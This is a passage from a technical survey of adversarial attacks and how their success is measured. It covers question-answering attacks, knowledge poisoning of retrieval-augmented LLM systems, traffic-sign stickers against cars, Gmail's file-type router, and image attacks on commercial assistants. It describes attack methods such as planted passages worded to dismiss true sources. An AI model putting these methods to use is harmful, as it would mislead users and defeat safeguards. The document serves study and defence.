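The sentence looks relevant but isn't about Tesla, so the correct answer is still Prague. Jia and Liang tried up to five versions of each sentence and kept the one that produced the model's worst answer. Across sixteen published models, average F1 fell from 75.4% to 36.4%. When they picked one version at random instead, F1 fell to 46.6%, so about ten points of the larger drop came from choosing the worst of several attempts.

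People's F1 also fell, from 92.6% to 79.5%, when each question was scored on the version they did worst on. This exaggerates the effect, since five groups of people have five chances to make an ordinary mistake. On one randomly chosen version of each question, people scored 89.2%. Models took their answer from the added sentence in 96.6% of their errors, compared with 27.3% for people. A manual check of 100 of one model's failures found only one in which the added sentence could count as answering the question.

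A more extreme version of the attack added ten words, drawn from common words and the question, in whatever order most reduced the model's performance. Average F1 on four models fell from 75.7% to 6.7%. The added text was gibberish and would fail any test of fluency, but it still did not change the right answer.

Jia and Liang's attack makes the model change its answer when it should not, yet they call the weakness overstability, which is another name for undersensitivity. They reason that the model ignores the difference between Tesla in 1880 and Tadakatsu in 1881, and so accepts a sentence that answers another question. The attack's outcome places it in the first row of the table, but its cause is the kind of insensitivity that produces the failures in the second row. An engineer who saw only the changed answers might train the model to respond less to its input and make the underlying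 problem worse.

Training one model on passages with added sentences raised its F1 under that attack from 34.8% to 70.4%, but helped little against a variant. When Jia and Liang moved the added sentence from the end of the passage to the beginning and used different false answers, the retrained model scored 39.2%, against 34.3% for the original, so it had mostly learned to ignore the last sentence and to reject certain names. Welbl and colleagues trained models on altered questions instead. This made the models less undersensitive without lowering their accuracy on ordinary questions, and improved their results on Jia and Liang's passages.

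### Which words the answer depended on

To find out which words a model ignores, Mudrakarta and colleagues gave each word of the question an attribution, which is a share of the credit for the model's answer. They used integrated gradients, a method mentioned earlier for images. It compares the question with a baseline, here an empty question about the same photograph, and moves gradually from one to the other. If F is the probability of the answer, x the numbers that represent the question and b those of the baseline, the attribution of each number is

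attributionᵢ = (xᵢ − bᵢ) × average slope of F with respect to xᵢ on the way from b to x

Adding up the attributions of the numbers in a word's embedding gives the attribution of the word.

Suppose a question has two words that matter, "how" and "bricks", each represented by a number that rises from 0 to 1. The probability of "very" is 0.2 + 0.6 × how × bricks, so it is 0.2 for the empty question and 0.8 for the full one. The slope for "how" is 0.6 × bricks, which rises steadily from 0 to 0.6 and averages 0.3. Each word gets an attribution of 0.3, and the two add up to the total rise of 0.6. The attributions would be the same if each word had raised the probability by 0.3 independently of the other. As with Shapley values, the numbers don't show whether the effect of one part depends on another.

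The display colours each word of the question. Red words raised the probability of the answer, blue words lowered it, and grey words had almost no effect. In the question about the bricks, only a few words, such as "how" and "bricks", had a high attribution. An engineer can quickly spot a grey word that is essential to a human reader and replace it to test whether the answer changes.

The software scales the colours to the largest attribution in each question, so an engineer cannot compare their intensity between questions, as with separately scaled activation maps. The researchers also left out every question for which the model gave the same answer when the question was empty. That hides some of the worst undersensitivity, since the model kept 44.3% of its original accuracy with no question. With every word except "color" deleted from the questions, it kept more than half.

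#### From attributions to attacks

Attributions also showed that the model relied heavily on words with little content. Mudrakarta and colleagues used such words to write three harmless phrases and put each in front of the questions. One of them, "in not many words", reduced the model's accuracy from 61.1% to 32.5%. The model answered just 19% of the questions correctly with all three phrases, compared with 46.9% for three control phrases made of words with low attributions, such as "tell me".

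These phrases exposed oversensitivity in the same model that had ignored the word "spherical". In another test, the researchers replaced the subject of each question with an unrelated noun, such as "tweet" or "childhood". The model gave the same answer to 75.6% of the questions it had originally answered correctly. Some of those answers may still have been acceptable, and many of the new questions had no sensible answer, so the figure measures how little the subject affected the model's answers and is not strictly an error rate.

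A second model answered questions about tables by choosing a sequence of operations, such as selecting a row or finding a minimum. Four phrases made of words that triggered the wrong operations reduced its accuracy from 33.5% to 3.3% when combined. Two control phrases reduced it to 27.1%. The attack had a slight advantage because it combined more phrases, but each attack phrase alone also reduced accuracy more than either control phrase did.

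This model sometimes answered correctly for the wrong reason. When asked which nation had earned the most gold medals, it chose the first row, which was correct because the table listed the nations by rank. On tables with altered contents and row order, its accuracy fell to 23%.

Attributions also helped predict which of Jia and Liang's sentences would fool a reading model. When the added sentence lacked a noun or adjective the model relied on, the attack failed 63% of the time, compared with 40% for other sentences.

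Highlighted words can also guide people who write new questions. In *Trick Me If You Can* (Wallace, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2018), quiz enthusiasts wrote questions while seeing a model's guesses and the words behind them. They started with an answer and wrote clues to it, so nobody had to check whether an edit had changed the right answer. One model that the writers had never targeted got 32.4% of these questions right, compared with 54.1% of ordinary ones. Human players did at least as well on the new questions (89.7% correct) as on ordinary ones (84.2%).

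### Word replacement in 2025

QA-Attack ranks words automatically by combining two scores. The first is attention, the weight that a language model gives each word of the passage as it processes the question. The second is the fall in the log-probability of the right answer when the word is missing:

importance of word *i* = ln P(answer | question, passage) − ln P(answer | question, passage without word *i*)

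If removing a word lowers the probability from 0.8 to 0.4, its importance is ln 2, or about 0.69. In the standard setting, the attack selects the five words with the highest combined score and considers two replacements for each. BERT generates the replacements by filling in the blank.

Li and colleagues found that the attack cut the F1 score of T5, an older Google language model, from 88.9% to 4.67% on SQuAD, with a modification rate of 7.24% and a perplexity of 125. A defence that replaces rare words with common ones raised the exact match score under attack from 5.68% to 21.03%, and training with randomly hidden words raised it to 30.26%. Larger versions of BERT were only slightly harder to fool than small ones.

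The scores reported for T5 are inconsistent. Every exact match has an F1 of 1, so average F1 cannot be lower than the exact match rate. Yet F1 is 4.67% and exact match is 5.68% on SQuAD, and on a set of questions about news articles F1 is 3.61% and exact match is 24.42%. At least one of the measures must differ from its usual definition or contain an error, so the precise figures are unreliable.

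There is also no evidence that the right answers stayed the same. A word that fits the blank is not necessarily a synonym, because words like "rose" and "fell" fit many of the same sentences. The published algorithm ranks every word in the passage and has no step that protects the answer. If it replaced "Prague" with "Vienna", a model that answered "Vienna" would be reading correctly. For yes-or-no questions, Li and colleagues observe that changing "always" to "sometimes" can reverse the correct answer, but the score still counts the model's new answer as wrong. They state that human perception was not a focus of their research. Without a human check, an unknown part of the reported drop belongs in the bottom right of the table, where the model was right to change its answer.

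### Systems that retrieve documents first

Many current systems use retrieval-augmented generation, which means they search a collection of documents and give the best passages to a language model. An attacker who can edit the collection can attack the system without altering the user's question. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) calls this knowledge poisoning and defines it as inserting malicious content before retrieval. Despite its name, the attack does not change the model's training data.

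The attack has to get through two stages. As *ToxicRAG* (2026) points out, the system must retrieve the planted passage, and the model must then adopt its claim. If the passage plays no part when the system fails to retrieve it, then

success rate = chance of retrieval × chance that the passage changes the answer once retrieved

If a planted passage has a 60% chance of being retrieved and, once retrieved, an 80% chance of changing the answer, the attack's success rate is 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48. Another system might reach the same 48% with 0.96 × 0.5. Halving either factor halves the success rate, so an engineer should look for the factor that can be reduced most without harming ordinary answers. In the first system, 80% of the retrieved passages change the answer, so the engineer should first try to improve how the model handles conflicting evidence. In the second, nearly all planted passages are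 retrieved, so the engineer might filter the search results or restrict who can add documents.

In *Architecture Matters*, Korn (2026) measured both stages with 921 factual questions and one planted passage for each. Korn kept only questions for which the search found a correct passage when there was no attack. Every system used GPT-5-mini. The plain design retrieved ten passages and answered at once. In the agentic design, the model decided what to search for and could search again. The recursive design gave the model about 2,600 passages, which it examined by writing and running code. All three answered about 92% of questions correctly without an attack.

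One kind of planted passage simply stated a wrong answer. The other came from *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025). Its wording made retrieval almost certain and dismissed sources with the right answer as out of date. A language model judged the answers, so these rates also include some judge error:

| Design | Planted passage | Retrieved | Fooled once retrieved | Fooled overall |
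|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | Simple | 61.5% | 52.1% | 32.8% |
| Agentic | Simple | 61.5% | 17.1% | 11.4% |
| Recursive | Simple | 94.5% | 18.9% | 18.7% |
| Plain | Optimised | about 100% | 83.0% | 83.0% |
| Agentic | Optimised | about 100% | 45.9% | 45.9% |
| Recursive | Optimised | about 100% | 27.0% | 27.0% |

The products are slightly below the overall rates for simple passages. For the plain design, 0.615 × 0.521 gives 32.0%, while the overall rate is 32.8%, because a system sometimes gives the attacker's answer without retrieving the passage. For the agentic design, Korn counted only the first search, and a later search may have found the passage.

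The split explains why the recursive design did worse than the agentic one against simple passages. The two were about equally hard to fool once they had the passage, but the recursive design took in so much text that it nearly always included the passage. Every design retrieved the optimised passages, and the recursive design did best against them, possibly because the model compared sources more carefully or because one false passage has less influence among 2,600 than among ten. Korn could not tell which explanation was correct.

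Korn also concluded that, for three of four designs, the optimised passages owed their advantage mainly to their effect on the model after retrieval. The exception was a design in which several models debate, where simple passages, once retrieved, fooled the system 53.2% of the time and optimised ones 51.9%. For the plain design, the answer depends on the order of the calculation. Whichever changes first, retrieval (rising to 100%) or wording, adds about 19 points to the success rate, and the other then adds about 31. This assumes that the model is equally easy to fool on questions where the search missed the simple passage. Because the two factors multiply, neither has a fixed contribution of its own, much as with interacting regions of an image.

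#### Rates that do not multiply

Some published measures resemble the two factors but are defined differently. *Poisoned-MRAG* (2025) reports an attack success rate for retrieval and another for generation, but the second is a share of all questions, so it already includes the effect of retrieval. In the earlier example these rates would be 60% and 48%, and multiplying them would give a meaningless 29%. *ToxicRAG* counts retrieval as successful if the system finds any planted document, even one meant for a different question. Dividing the overall success rate by that figure would make the model look harder to fool than it is.

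*Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) uses F1 to measure how well the search finds planted texts, not to score the words of an answer. If the attacker plants one text and the system retrieves five, precision is at most 1 ÷ 5 = 0.2. Even with perfect recall, F1 is then only 2 × 0.2 × 1 ÷ 1.2 = 0.33, so a low score can mean that the system retrieved the planted text every time.

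The number of planted texts also matters. According to Korn, *PoisonedRAG* (2024) reached success rates above 90% with five texts planted and five retrieved for each question, so the model might see no true passage. Such a test shows whether a model follows its sources, but not how it chooses between them. Some attacks failed because the planted text accidentally contained the right answer.

#### What happens after retrieval

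Fasolino (2026), in *In RAG We Trust?*, isolated the second stage by altering passages after the system had retrieved them. The system gave three passages to Llama 3.1, in the version with 8 billion parameters, and told it to answer only from them or reply "Not enough information". Fasolino swapped names, changed numbers or inserted negations, then counted how often a previously correct answer stopped being correct:

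| Passages altered | Correct answers lost | Answers that repeat the false content | Answers that decline to commit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.4% | 0% | 31.3% |
| 1 | 35.7% | 10.8% | 34.8% |
| 2 | 54.0% | 23.5% | 46.0% |
| 3 | 72.0% | 15.2% | 62.9% |

The first column uses only questions that the model had answered correctly with unaltered passages, while the other two use all answers. The test had only 37 different questions, and the 95% confidence interval for three altered passages runs from 52% to 92%. The rows also contain different mixes of questions, because the software could alter a passage only if it found something to change. Attempts to change a number in all three passages succeeded in 6% of cases. Some of the rise may therefore reflect which questions had passages that were easy to alter.

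The row with no altered passages is an important control. An earlier version of the study had a programming error that altered one passage even when it was set to alter none, so its baseline already included an attack. Fasolino withdrew that baseline, along with a ranking of the three kinds of alteration.

A model that repeats a false passage may have read it correctly. If the passage placed the Eiffel Tower in Madrid, a reading test would mark "Madrid" correct, and a model that still answered "Paris" would be undersensitive to its source. But the system's users want the truth, and the instruction to answer only from the passages prevents the model from using what it knows. The model answered 83.7% of the questions correctly when it had no passages and was allowed to use its own knowledge. With three true but irrelevant passages and the usual instruction, it declined to answer every time.

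Declining to commit also does not guarantee that an answer is safe, since more than half of the answers that repeated false content did so too. But an engineer who saw only the 72% might look for a model that is harder to deceive, when many of the lost answers were probably refusals that the prompt encouraged. Changing the instruction so that the model may use its own knowledge would be a simpler first experiment, provided the engineer also checks that the model still changes its answer when a true document contains newer information.

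## System-level success: when a fooled model makes the system fail

An attack succeeds at the system level when the whole system gives the wrong answer or takes the wrong action. The rate of such successes can be far below or far above the model's error rate under attack. In a retrieval system, a planted document misleads the user only if the search finds it and the model then repeats it. Other pipelines also have steps between a fooled model and a harmful result.

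*On the Exploitability of Audio Machine Learning Pipelines to Surreptitious Adversarial Examples* (Travers, Licollari and colleagues, 2021) represents a pipeline as a chain, x → s₁ → … → s_N → t, where x is the raw input, each s is the output of a preprocessing step, and t is the model's final label. Attackers can enter the chain, and defenders can check it, at any point.

Their own subject is voice authentication, where software turns a recording into a spectrogram, a picture of its frequencies over time. In the full spectrogram of a real sound, one half mirrors the other. Attacks that directly altered the spectrogram broke this symmetry, and one line of code detected all of them. An attacker who knows about the check can preserve the symmetry, but needs a larger perturbation and more computation. People can also detect some attacks that fool the speech model. When one attack hid a spoken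 command in a song, listeners with minimal training recognised the recordings as abnormal 93.7% of the time.

### Preprocessing

Blurring and JPEG compression discard fine detail, which makes up most of a small perturbation, but how much of an attack survives them varies widely. *MissClick* (2026) attacks models that look at a screenshot and choose where to click. Compression or a slight blur cut its success rate on one model from 75% to below 21%. *The Boy Who Cried Wolf* (2026) makes a moderation model flag harmless images as unsafe. Compression at the same quality setting lowered its success rate only from 78.4% to 71.2%. *Does AI Reviewer See the Full Picture?* (2026) tests figures altered to raise the score that an AI reviewer gives a scientific paper. Projected gradient descent raised scores by 12.2 points on average, and by 8.9 after resizing and compression.

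The *MissClick* attack did not account for the preprocessing, and an attacker who does can regain some of the success lost to it. *Preference Redirection via Attention Concentration* (2026) describes an attack on agents that operate a computer, which succeeded 22.6% of the time when the system compressed the images and 41.3% when the attacker had planned for the compression. Khalid, Hanif and colleagues (2018) similarly found in *FAdeML* that smoothing filters cancelled three standard attacks on traffic sign recognition, but a fourth attack, designed with the filter in mind, still worked.

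The attacker may not know which preprocessing a system uses. In face recognition, the system first has to find the face in the picture, and products differ in how they do this. According to *Investigating Adversarial Robustness against Preprocessing used in Blackbox Face Recognition* (2025), attacks transferred better when they accounted for such differences.

An attack's success also depends on whether the attacker acts before or after the preprocessing. In *Compression as an Adversarial Amplifier Through Decision Space Reduction*, Evans, Jandu and colleagues (2026) studied attackers who alter an image that the system has already compressed. On CIFAR-100, a single-step attack reduced a ResNet-18's accuracy to 23.4% on uncompressed images and 8.5% on compressed ones. They attribute this to compression moving an image closer to the boundary with other classes, which makes a perturbation of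 the same size more likely to push it across. Compression alone may account for part of the gap, since in the *MissClick* tests it lowered accuracy on unaltered screenshots from 84.2% to 79.3%.

### Thirty attacks on four cars

The most thorough test of a complete system concerns traffic signs. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) borrowed or rented four popular car models from 2023 and 2024 for *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, presented at the NDSS security symposium in 2025. They chose three published attacks, RP2, SIB and FTE, which use printed stickers to stop a neural model from detecting a sign.

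One car recognised only stop signs, two recognised only speed limit signs, and one recognised both, so there were five functions to attack. The team built each attack on two substitute models, for 30 combinations. They drove past each sign three times, at 5 mph, on the roof of a car park.

The researchers judged success by what the dashboard showed when the driver needed the information. The dashboard had to show a stop sign before the car passed it, and a speed limit as the car passed. An attack succeeded if the sign was missing from the dashboard at that moment. This measures the recognition function at the system level, but it doesn't show whether a car would have failed to brake or whether the driver would have seen the sign anyway.

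All the cars recognised the unaltered signs every time. Of the 30 attack combinations, 28 had no effect in any run and two worked in all three runs, for an overall success rate of 6.67%. The original papers had reported an average of 51.6% for transfer between models.

| Attack | Transfer rate in the original paper | Combinations that worked on the cars |
|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 18.9% | 1 of 10 |
| SIB | 46.1% | 1 of 10 |
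| FTE | 89.8% | 0 of 10 |

Both successes were against the stop sign display of the car that recognised both kinds of sign. It was completely reliable with ordinary signs but failed every time under two of the six attacks on it. The attack with the highest published success rate failed on every car, although its inventors had reported fooling a commercial vehicle whose make they did not name.

The fall from 51.6% to 6.67% can't be attributed to the surrounding system alone, because the first figure comes from research models and the second from commercial products, which contain different models, and the two studies define success differently. The attacks' inventors had also not released their code, so Wang, Xie and colleagues rebuilt the attacks. Against the models they were built on, two of the rebuilt attacks performed about as well as the originals and the third did better.

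The team also ran each combination only three times. It argues that it can't calculate statistical significance for a combination whose runs all ended the same way, and that further runs would probably agree. But the confidence interval given earlier for success rates also applies here, and it extends from 0% to about 62% for no successes in three runs. The results show that these attacks don't work on commercial cars in general, but not that any one of the 28 failures was certain.

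In an earlier test, *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019), Morgulis, Kreines and colleagues at the car supplier Harman wanted to know only whether anyone could fool a production car at all. They made altered speed limit signs on their own classifiers, expecting fewer than 5% to transfer, and some fooled the car in drive-by tests. One working sign was enough to answer their question, but it could not show how often such signs work or on how many kinds of car.

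### A sign the car remembers

Wang, Xie and colleagues suspected that the cars had a kind of memory. To test this, they showed a sign to a parked car for one to three seconds, took it away, waited up to a minute, and then drove past where it had stood. Three of the four car models behaved as if the sign were still there, and cleared the detection only after passing the spot. The researchers call this design spatial memorization. Ordinary object tracking keeps a detection for about three seconds at most.

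With such a memory, a hiding attack must succeed at every moment when the car could detect the sign, because one detection is enough for the display. An attack that makes the car see a sign that isn't there needs only one success. Suppose the car has ten independent chances to detect something on its way to the sign:

- An attack that hides the sign 90% of the time at each moment succeeds overall with probability 0.9¹⁰, or 35%.
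- An attack that fakes a sign only 10% of the time at each moment succeeds with probability 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%.

The weaker attack is therefore almost twice as likely to succeed at the system level.

But the moments are probably not independent. Consecutive frames are nearly identical, with the same sticker on the same sign in the same light, so a model that misses the sign in one frame will probably miss it in the next. If all ten moments always had the same outcome, hiding would succeed 90% of the time and faking 10%, the same rates as at the model level. Real rates should lie between these and the rates for independent moments. In the road tests, every combination either worked in all three runs or failed in all three, which suggests that the outcomes were strongly linked.

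Memory also cannot be the whole reason the attacks failed. The one car without it recognised only stop signs, and all six attacks on that car failed. The one function the attacks defeated had the memory. A simpler explanation for many of the failures is that the stickers did not transfer to the models inside the cars. Wang, Xie and colleagues call memory only a potential major factor, and they could not separate the two causes because the manufacturers' software is closed.

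### System-level rates from model-level rates

Few researchers can rent a fleet of cars, so the team also derived formulas that estimate system-level success from tests on an ordinary model. The tester divides the approach to the sign into *n* equal stretches and measures the attack's success rate in each, f₁ to fₙ. If the car can detect the sign from a distance *d*, travels at speed *v*, and needs a time *t* to memorise a sign, it has m = d ÷ (v × t) chances. The estimates are then

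hiding: SysHA = (f₁ × f₂ × … × fₙ)^(m/n)

faking: SysAA = 1 − [(1 − f₁) × (1 − f₂) × … × (1 − fₙ)]^(m/n)

If the rate is the same in every stretch, these reduce to the calculation for ten moments above. If the rates differ, hiding depends most on the weakest stretch and faking on the strongest. For example, an attack that never works in the far half of the approach and always works in the near half has an average rate of 50%. It always succeeds at faking a sign but never at hiding one, because the car has already stored the real sign in memory before reaching the near half.

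The team measured the three hiding attacks again over the last 30 metres before a stop sign, this time with full access to the model:

| Attack | Average over all distances | Worst stretch of 5 metres | Estimated system-level rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 56.8% | 10.0% | 6.6% |
| SIB | 87.1% | 56.6% | 45.1% |
| FTE | 47.5% | 3.1% | 5.2% |

RP2 succeeded almost every time beyond 20 metres, but the model usually detected the sign between 5 and 10 metres. Averaging the results across distances hides this difference. In transfer tests on six other models, the three attacks had an average success rate of 39.1% and an estimated system-level success rate of 12.6%.

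Applying the formulas also reverses a published ranking. SIB has a hiding version and a faking version, and hiding looked more effective by the average rate. At the system level, faking succeeded more often, with 87.6% against 45.1% for attackers with full access and 64.2% against 12.4% for transfer attacks. Another published improvement, a sign with a second pattern nested inside the first, raised the average success rate of a faking attack from below 70% to above 80%. It added little at the system level, where the estimated rate rose only from 98.2% to 100%.

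Conversely, a defence against a hiding attack has to work only once before the car reaches the sign, but a defence against a faking attack has to work every time. Attacks that turn one sign into another are harder to classify because the outcome depends on which reading the car keeps. If it keeps its first reading, the one taken farthest from the sign decides the outcome. If a later reading of a speed limit replaces an earlier one, the reading taken closest to the sign decides it.

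The estimates depend heavily on *t*, which only the manufacturers know. The road tests showed only that one second is long enough, so the team averaged over values of *t* from 0.05 to 1 second and speeds from 25 to 35 mph. For RP2 at 30 mph, the formula gives about 15% if *t* is one second and about 2% if it is half a second.

Speed matters for the same reason. If an attack has a 90% chance of hiding a sign at each moment, and *t* is one second, then over 30 metres it should succeed 79% of the time at 30 mph but only 24% of the time at 5 mph, the speed used in the road tests. The slow driving may therefore have made the cars look safer than they would be in traffic.

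The researchers take the low transfer rates in both the formula and the road tests as support for the memory explanation. But the 12.6% assumes normal driving speeds. At 5 mph, the same average rates would predict almost no successes, yet two combinations worked every time. The formulas give good reason not to average over distance, but they don't yet reliably predict results for a particular car.

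### When the system magnifies the error

Memory gives a car several chances to detect a hidden sign, but a pipeline can let one early mistake cancel all the later checks. Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues (2025) describe such a case at Google, where most of them worked, in *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System*.

Gmail scans attachments for malware, but its best scanners are too slow to run on every file. It therefore does a quick check for known signatures first, then uses a small model called Magika to help identify the file type and route the file to a specialised scanner. If Magika mistakes a PDF for another file type, the scanner for malicious PDFs never examines it, however good that scanner is.

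Suppose, for example, that the right scanner misses 1% of malicious files and the wrong one misses 95%. With perfect routing, 1% get through. If an attacker fools the router 90% of the time, the share rises to 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.856, or about 86%, even though the attacker doesn't have to fool the strongest model in the system.

In the study, changing 13 bytes made Magika misidentify 90% of files while leaving them usable. The researchers then developed a defence with Google's engineers, and Gmail has adopted it. Against the defended model, an attacker with large computing resources succeeded only 20% of the time, even after changing 50 bytes.

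These are success rates against the router. For Gmail as a whole, the evidence is one demonstration in which a malicious PDF reached a second account belonging to the researchers. Gmail also uses rules based on file names and other ways of identifying file types, and the demonstration worked only when these did not catch the file. Nasr and colleagues had permission from the Gmail team and report that the attack no longer works.

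The two rates also assume different attackers. Google had published Magika and was using the same version in Gmail, so the first attacker had an exact copy of the target. The second attacker had to rely on substitutes for a model with a secret component. Some of the improvement comes from no longer publishing the exact model in use. When the researchers retrained Magika privately, with no other defence, an attack built on one substitute succeeded 35% of the time with 10 changed bytes. But attackers who trained more substitutes recovered much of the lost success rate.

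Adversarial training, the usual remedy for image classifiers, reduced accuracy too much here. Training against changes of 10 bytes lowered accuracy on normal files from 99% to 97%, and training against changes of 15 bytes lowered it below 90%.

A perturbation budget also means less for files than for photographs. An altered photograph must still look the same to a person, but nobody compares the bytes of an attachment with an original. Nasr and colleagues acknowledge that the number of changed bytes is useful for comparing defences, but that a determined attacker could change more.

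### Commercial text services

The Gmail attack had to fool a model, but a text service can fail before its model receives the sentence. *Fall of Giants* (Pajola and Conti, 2021) tested 12 services from Amazon, Google, IBM and Microsoft by adding invisible characters to the negative words in 1,094 hateful tweets. Software has to convert text into numbers before a model can process it, and it may not recognise a word that contains an invisible character. Depending on the design, the software replaces the word with a symbol for "unknown" or drops it. The model's output is then correct for the sentence it receives, but that sentence no longer contains the hateful word.

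Pajola and Conti found that 11 of the 12 services were affected, eight of them strongly. These are the median scores for negativity from the four services that measure the sentiment of a text, on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Service | Original tweets | Light alteration | Heavy alteration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Comprehend | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| Google Cloud Natural Language | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| IBM Watson Natural Language Understanding | 0.92 | 0.56 | 0.13 |
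| Microsoft Text Analytics | 0.95 | 0.24 | 0.05 |

A service counted among the 11 if its scores changed in distribution at all. Microsoft's content moderator is one of them, though its median score for offensive content fell only from 0.99 to 0.97 under the light alteration and to 0.86 under the heavy one. A website that removed every post with a score above 0.8 would still have removed most of these tweets. Whether a lower score makes the system fail depends on the threshold at which the customer's software acts. The attacker also has no control over the result. In one test, Google Translate turned a death threat into an Italian declaration of love, a translation nobody had aimed for.

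A simple remedy is to remove invisible characters before the text reaches the model, which recovers the original sentence. When Pajola and Conti tried this on an open-source sentiment tool, its scores returned to normal. They informed all four companies, so the results describe the services as they were in 2021. The finding still matters because no test of the model alone could have revealed the weakness.

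### Images shown to commercial assistants

Researchers use transfer attacks built on open models to test large commercial assistants that accept pictures. They usually try to make the assistant interpret one picture as if it showed another. Outsiders cannot isolate the model, so these tests include any preprocessing that the provider applies.

In 2025, *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline* presented M-Attack, which succeeded more than 90% of the time against OpenAI's GPT-4.5, GPT-4o and o1. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting*, tried M-Attack on newer models and then improved it. The original attack succeeded 85% of the time against Claude Sonnet 5.5, and the improved version 97%. The original succeeded only 40% of the time against OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol, while the improved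 version succeeded 60% of the time against Astra and 61% against Sol.

OpenAI's newer models seem to resist the original attack much better than older ones did, but the improved version recovered much of the effectiveness the original had lost. *Grounding-Driven Attack* (2026) also found commercial models harder to fool by direct transfer than open ones. Its tests on GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-5.4 therefore used perturbations built on several substitute models at once.

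The rates of 60% to 97% for the assistants can't be compared directly with the 6.67% for the cars, because the tasks differ too much. An attacker gives the assistant an image file, and the assistant has one chance to interpret it. A sticker has to work after printing, in daylight and in front of a moving camera, and the car's memory gives it repeated chances to read the scene correctly. The success rates against the assistants also depend on how the evaluators judged free-text replies. A wrong description is a system-level failure only for someone who wanted the description. If a company uses the assistant to approve insurance claims from photographs, the relevant rate is the share of false claims that the company pays.

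### Do tests of single models overstate the risk?

Some security researchers think that testing models in isolation has made adversarial attacks look more dangerous than they are. Eykholt, Ahmed and colleagues (2024), of IBM Research and Stony Brook University, argue this in *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses*. Kevin Eykholt has some authority on the subject because he led the work on RP2, one of the three sign attacks.

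Eykholt and colleagues point out that a model is usually a small component of a larger system, and that an attacker has to reach it first. Their example is a published attack on software that looks for suspicious access to hospital records. The attacker, a doctor or nurse, makes extra requests to disguise an improper one. When the attacker knew the complete access logs, the improper request escaped detection 77% of the time and the extra requests 100%. With partial knowledge, these rates fell to 70% and 25%, so the extra requests would often have attracted attention themselves. Someone with access to the complete logs and the model would probably be in the hospital's IT department, and could bypass the software. They also cite a study of real phishing pages, whose makers had used blurring, cropping and misspelling rather than published attacks.

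Their own experiment examined the queries an attacker makes while searching for a perturbation. Without monitoring, two standard attacks eventually fooled an adversarially trained network in all 100 trials. With a detector that looked for series of very similar queries, one attack succeeded before detection in 7 trials and the other in 13.

The opposing view is that a defender should assume the worst. Athalye and colleagues wrote, "It is not meaningful to restrict the computational power of an adversary artificially", a claim that Eykholt and colleagues quote and dispute. Defences that looked strong against a limited attacker have repeatedly failed against a better one, and a system's other protections may change or disappear without anyone retesting the model.

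The monitoring experiment supports the critics less than it seems to. One of the two attacks needs the model's gradients, and an attacker who has those can work on a private copy, where the queries are not monitored. A transfer attack would also leave little or nothing to detect. Eykholt and colleagues also found that an attacker who spaced the suspicious queries widely enough succeeded almost every time, though this took many more queries. Monitoring is useful against outsiders who must experiment on the live system, but it would not have protected Gmail's router while the public could download an exact copy of it.

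The critics are right that a model's error rate is a poor estimate of the system's. Travers and colleagues reached a similar conclusion for audio, saying that earlier assumptions about attackers had led to an "overly pessimistic perspective". But a model's error rate can also understate the system's. An attack with a 10% chance of faking a sign at each moment looks harmless in a test of single frames, but may succeed most of the time against a car that remembers earlier detections. The text services failed even though their models made no errors. Testing the model alone therefore doesn't show the worst case for the system, even if the test assumes the strongest possible attacker on the model.

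Such tests also remain necessary because they supply the rates an engineer needs to work out where the system is exposed. The engineer needs the rate at each distance, for each file type or after each preprocessing step, not just an overall average. These rates should come from attacks that take the preprocessing into account. The engineer also needs to know whether the attacker must succeed at every step or only at one. If one success is enough, as with a faked sign or a misrouted file, even a low model-level rate justifies testing the complete system.

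## Diagnostic value: what displays tell engineers

A display has diagnostic value if it helps its user find the cause of a failure or a repair that works. For example, if a car fails to stop at altered stop signs, its engineers need to know whether the fault lies in the classifier, the preprocessing or the memory. A display can be clear, engaging or convincing without helping them locate the fault.

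*ACEA* (2026) uses an engaging display that presents attacks on a language model as a live game, with the attacker on the left, the model in the centre, the defender on the right, and speech bubbles for their moves. It also produces a table of turning points and a list of priorities for strengthening the defence. The list has diagnostic value if fixing its top items stops more attacks than fixing others would, regardless of how engaging the game is.

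Users' opinions are a poor guide to whether a display has helped them. In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*, Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) asked people to judge the fat content of meals with advice from a simulated AI that sometimes made mistakes. One type of explanation listed the ingredients the AI had recognised, and the other showed four meals it considered similar. People trusted and preferred the ingredient lists, but they noticed the AI's errors more often when shown the similar meals.

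### Practitioners describe pipelines

For *Industrial practitioners' mental models of adversarial machine learning* (2022), Bieringer, Grosse and colleagues interviewed 15 people who worked on machine learning at European start-ups and asked each to draw a project and mark where an attacker might strike. Eleven presented the project as a flow of steps, six mentioned several uses of machine learning or several pipelines, and five included the surrounding system. Most research on attacks, by contrast, examines one model at a time.

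The participants often confused attacks on models with ordinary security problems. One began by discussing altered inputs but moved on to whether the attacker would have the company's keys, which a transfer attack does not require. Seven doubted that real attackers had the motive or the ability. Eight mentioned measures that make attacks on models harder, but had often adopted them for other reasons.

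A display for such engineers should therefore show where in the pipeline a failure begins and what access the attacker needed. A broad overview would not be enough, since some participants who described threats at a high level struggled to be specific. One said that threats were "everywhere". The sample was small, and all the companies had fewer than 200 employees, because the two multinationals the researchers approached declined to take part. Companies with their own security teams may have different needs.

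### From one input to a whole data set

The simplest attack displays show what happened to a single input. *ADVERSARIAL-PLAYGROUND* (Norton and Qi, 2017) presents a web page for attacking a classifier of handwritten digits. The user chooses an attack, a digit, a strength and, for targeted attacks, a target label. The page then shows the original and altered digits side by side, each above a bar chart of the classifier's probabilities. An engineer can see whether the classifier gave the wrong label a narrow lead or a high probability, but not whether other digits would fail in the same way.

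Norton and Qi measured the performance of the software. Drawing the images in the user's browser cut the average wait from 4.8 to 3.3 seconds. At one setting, a modified attack took 0.48 seconds instead of 0.81 and succeeded just as often. Faster responses let people try more settings, but Norton and Qi didn't measure what people learned or whether they drew better conclusions.

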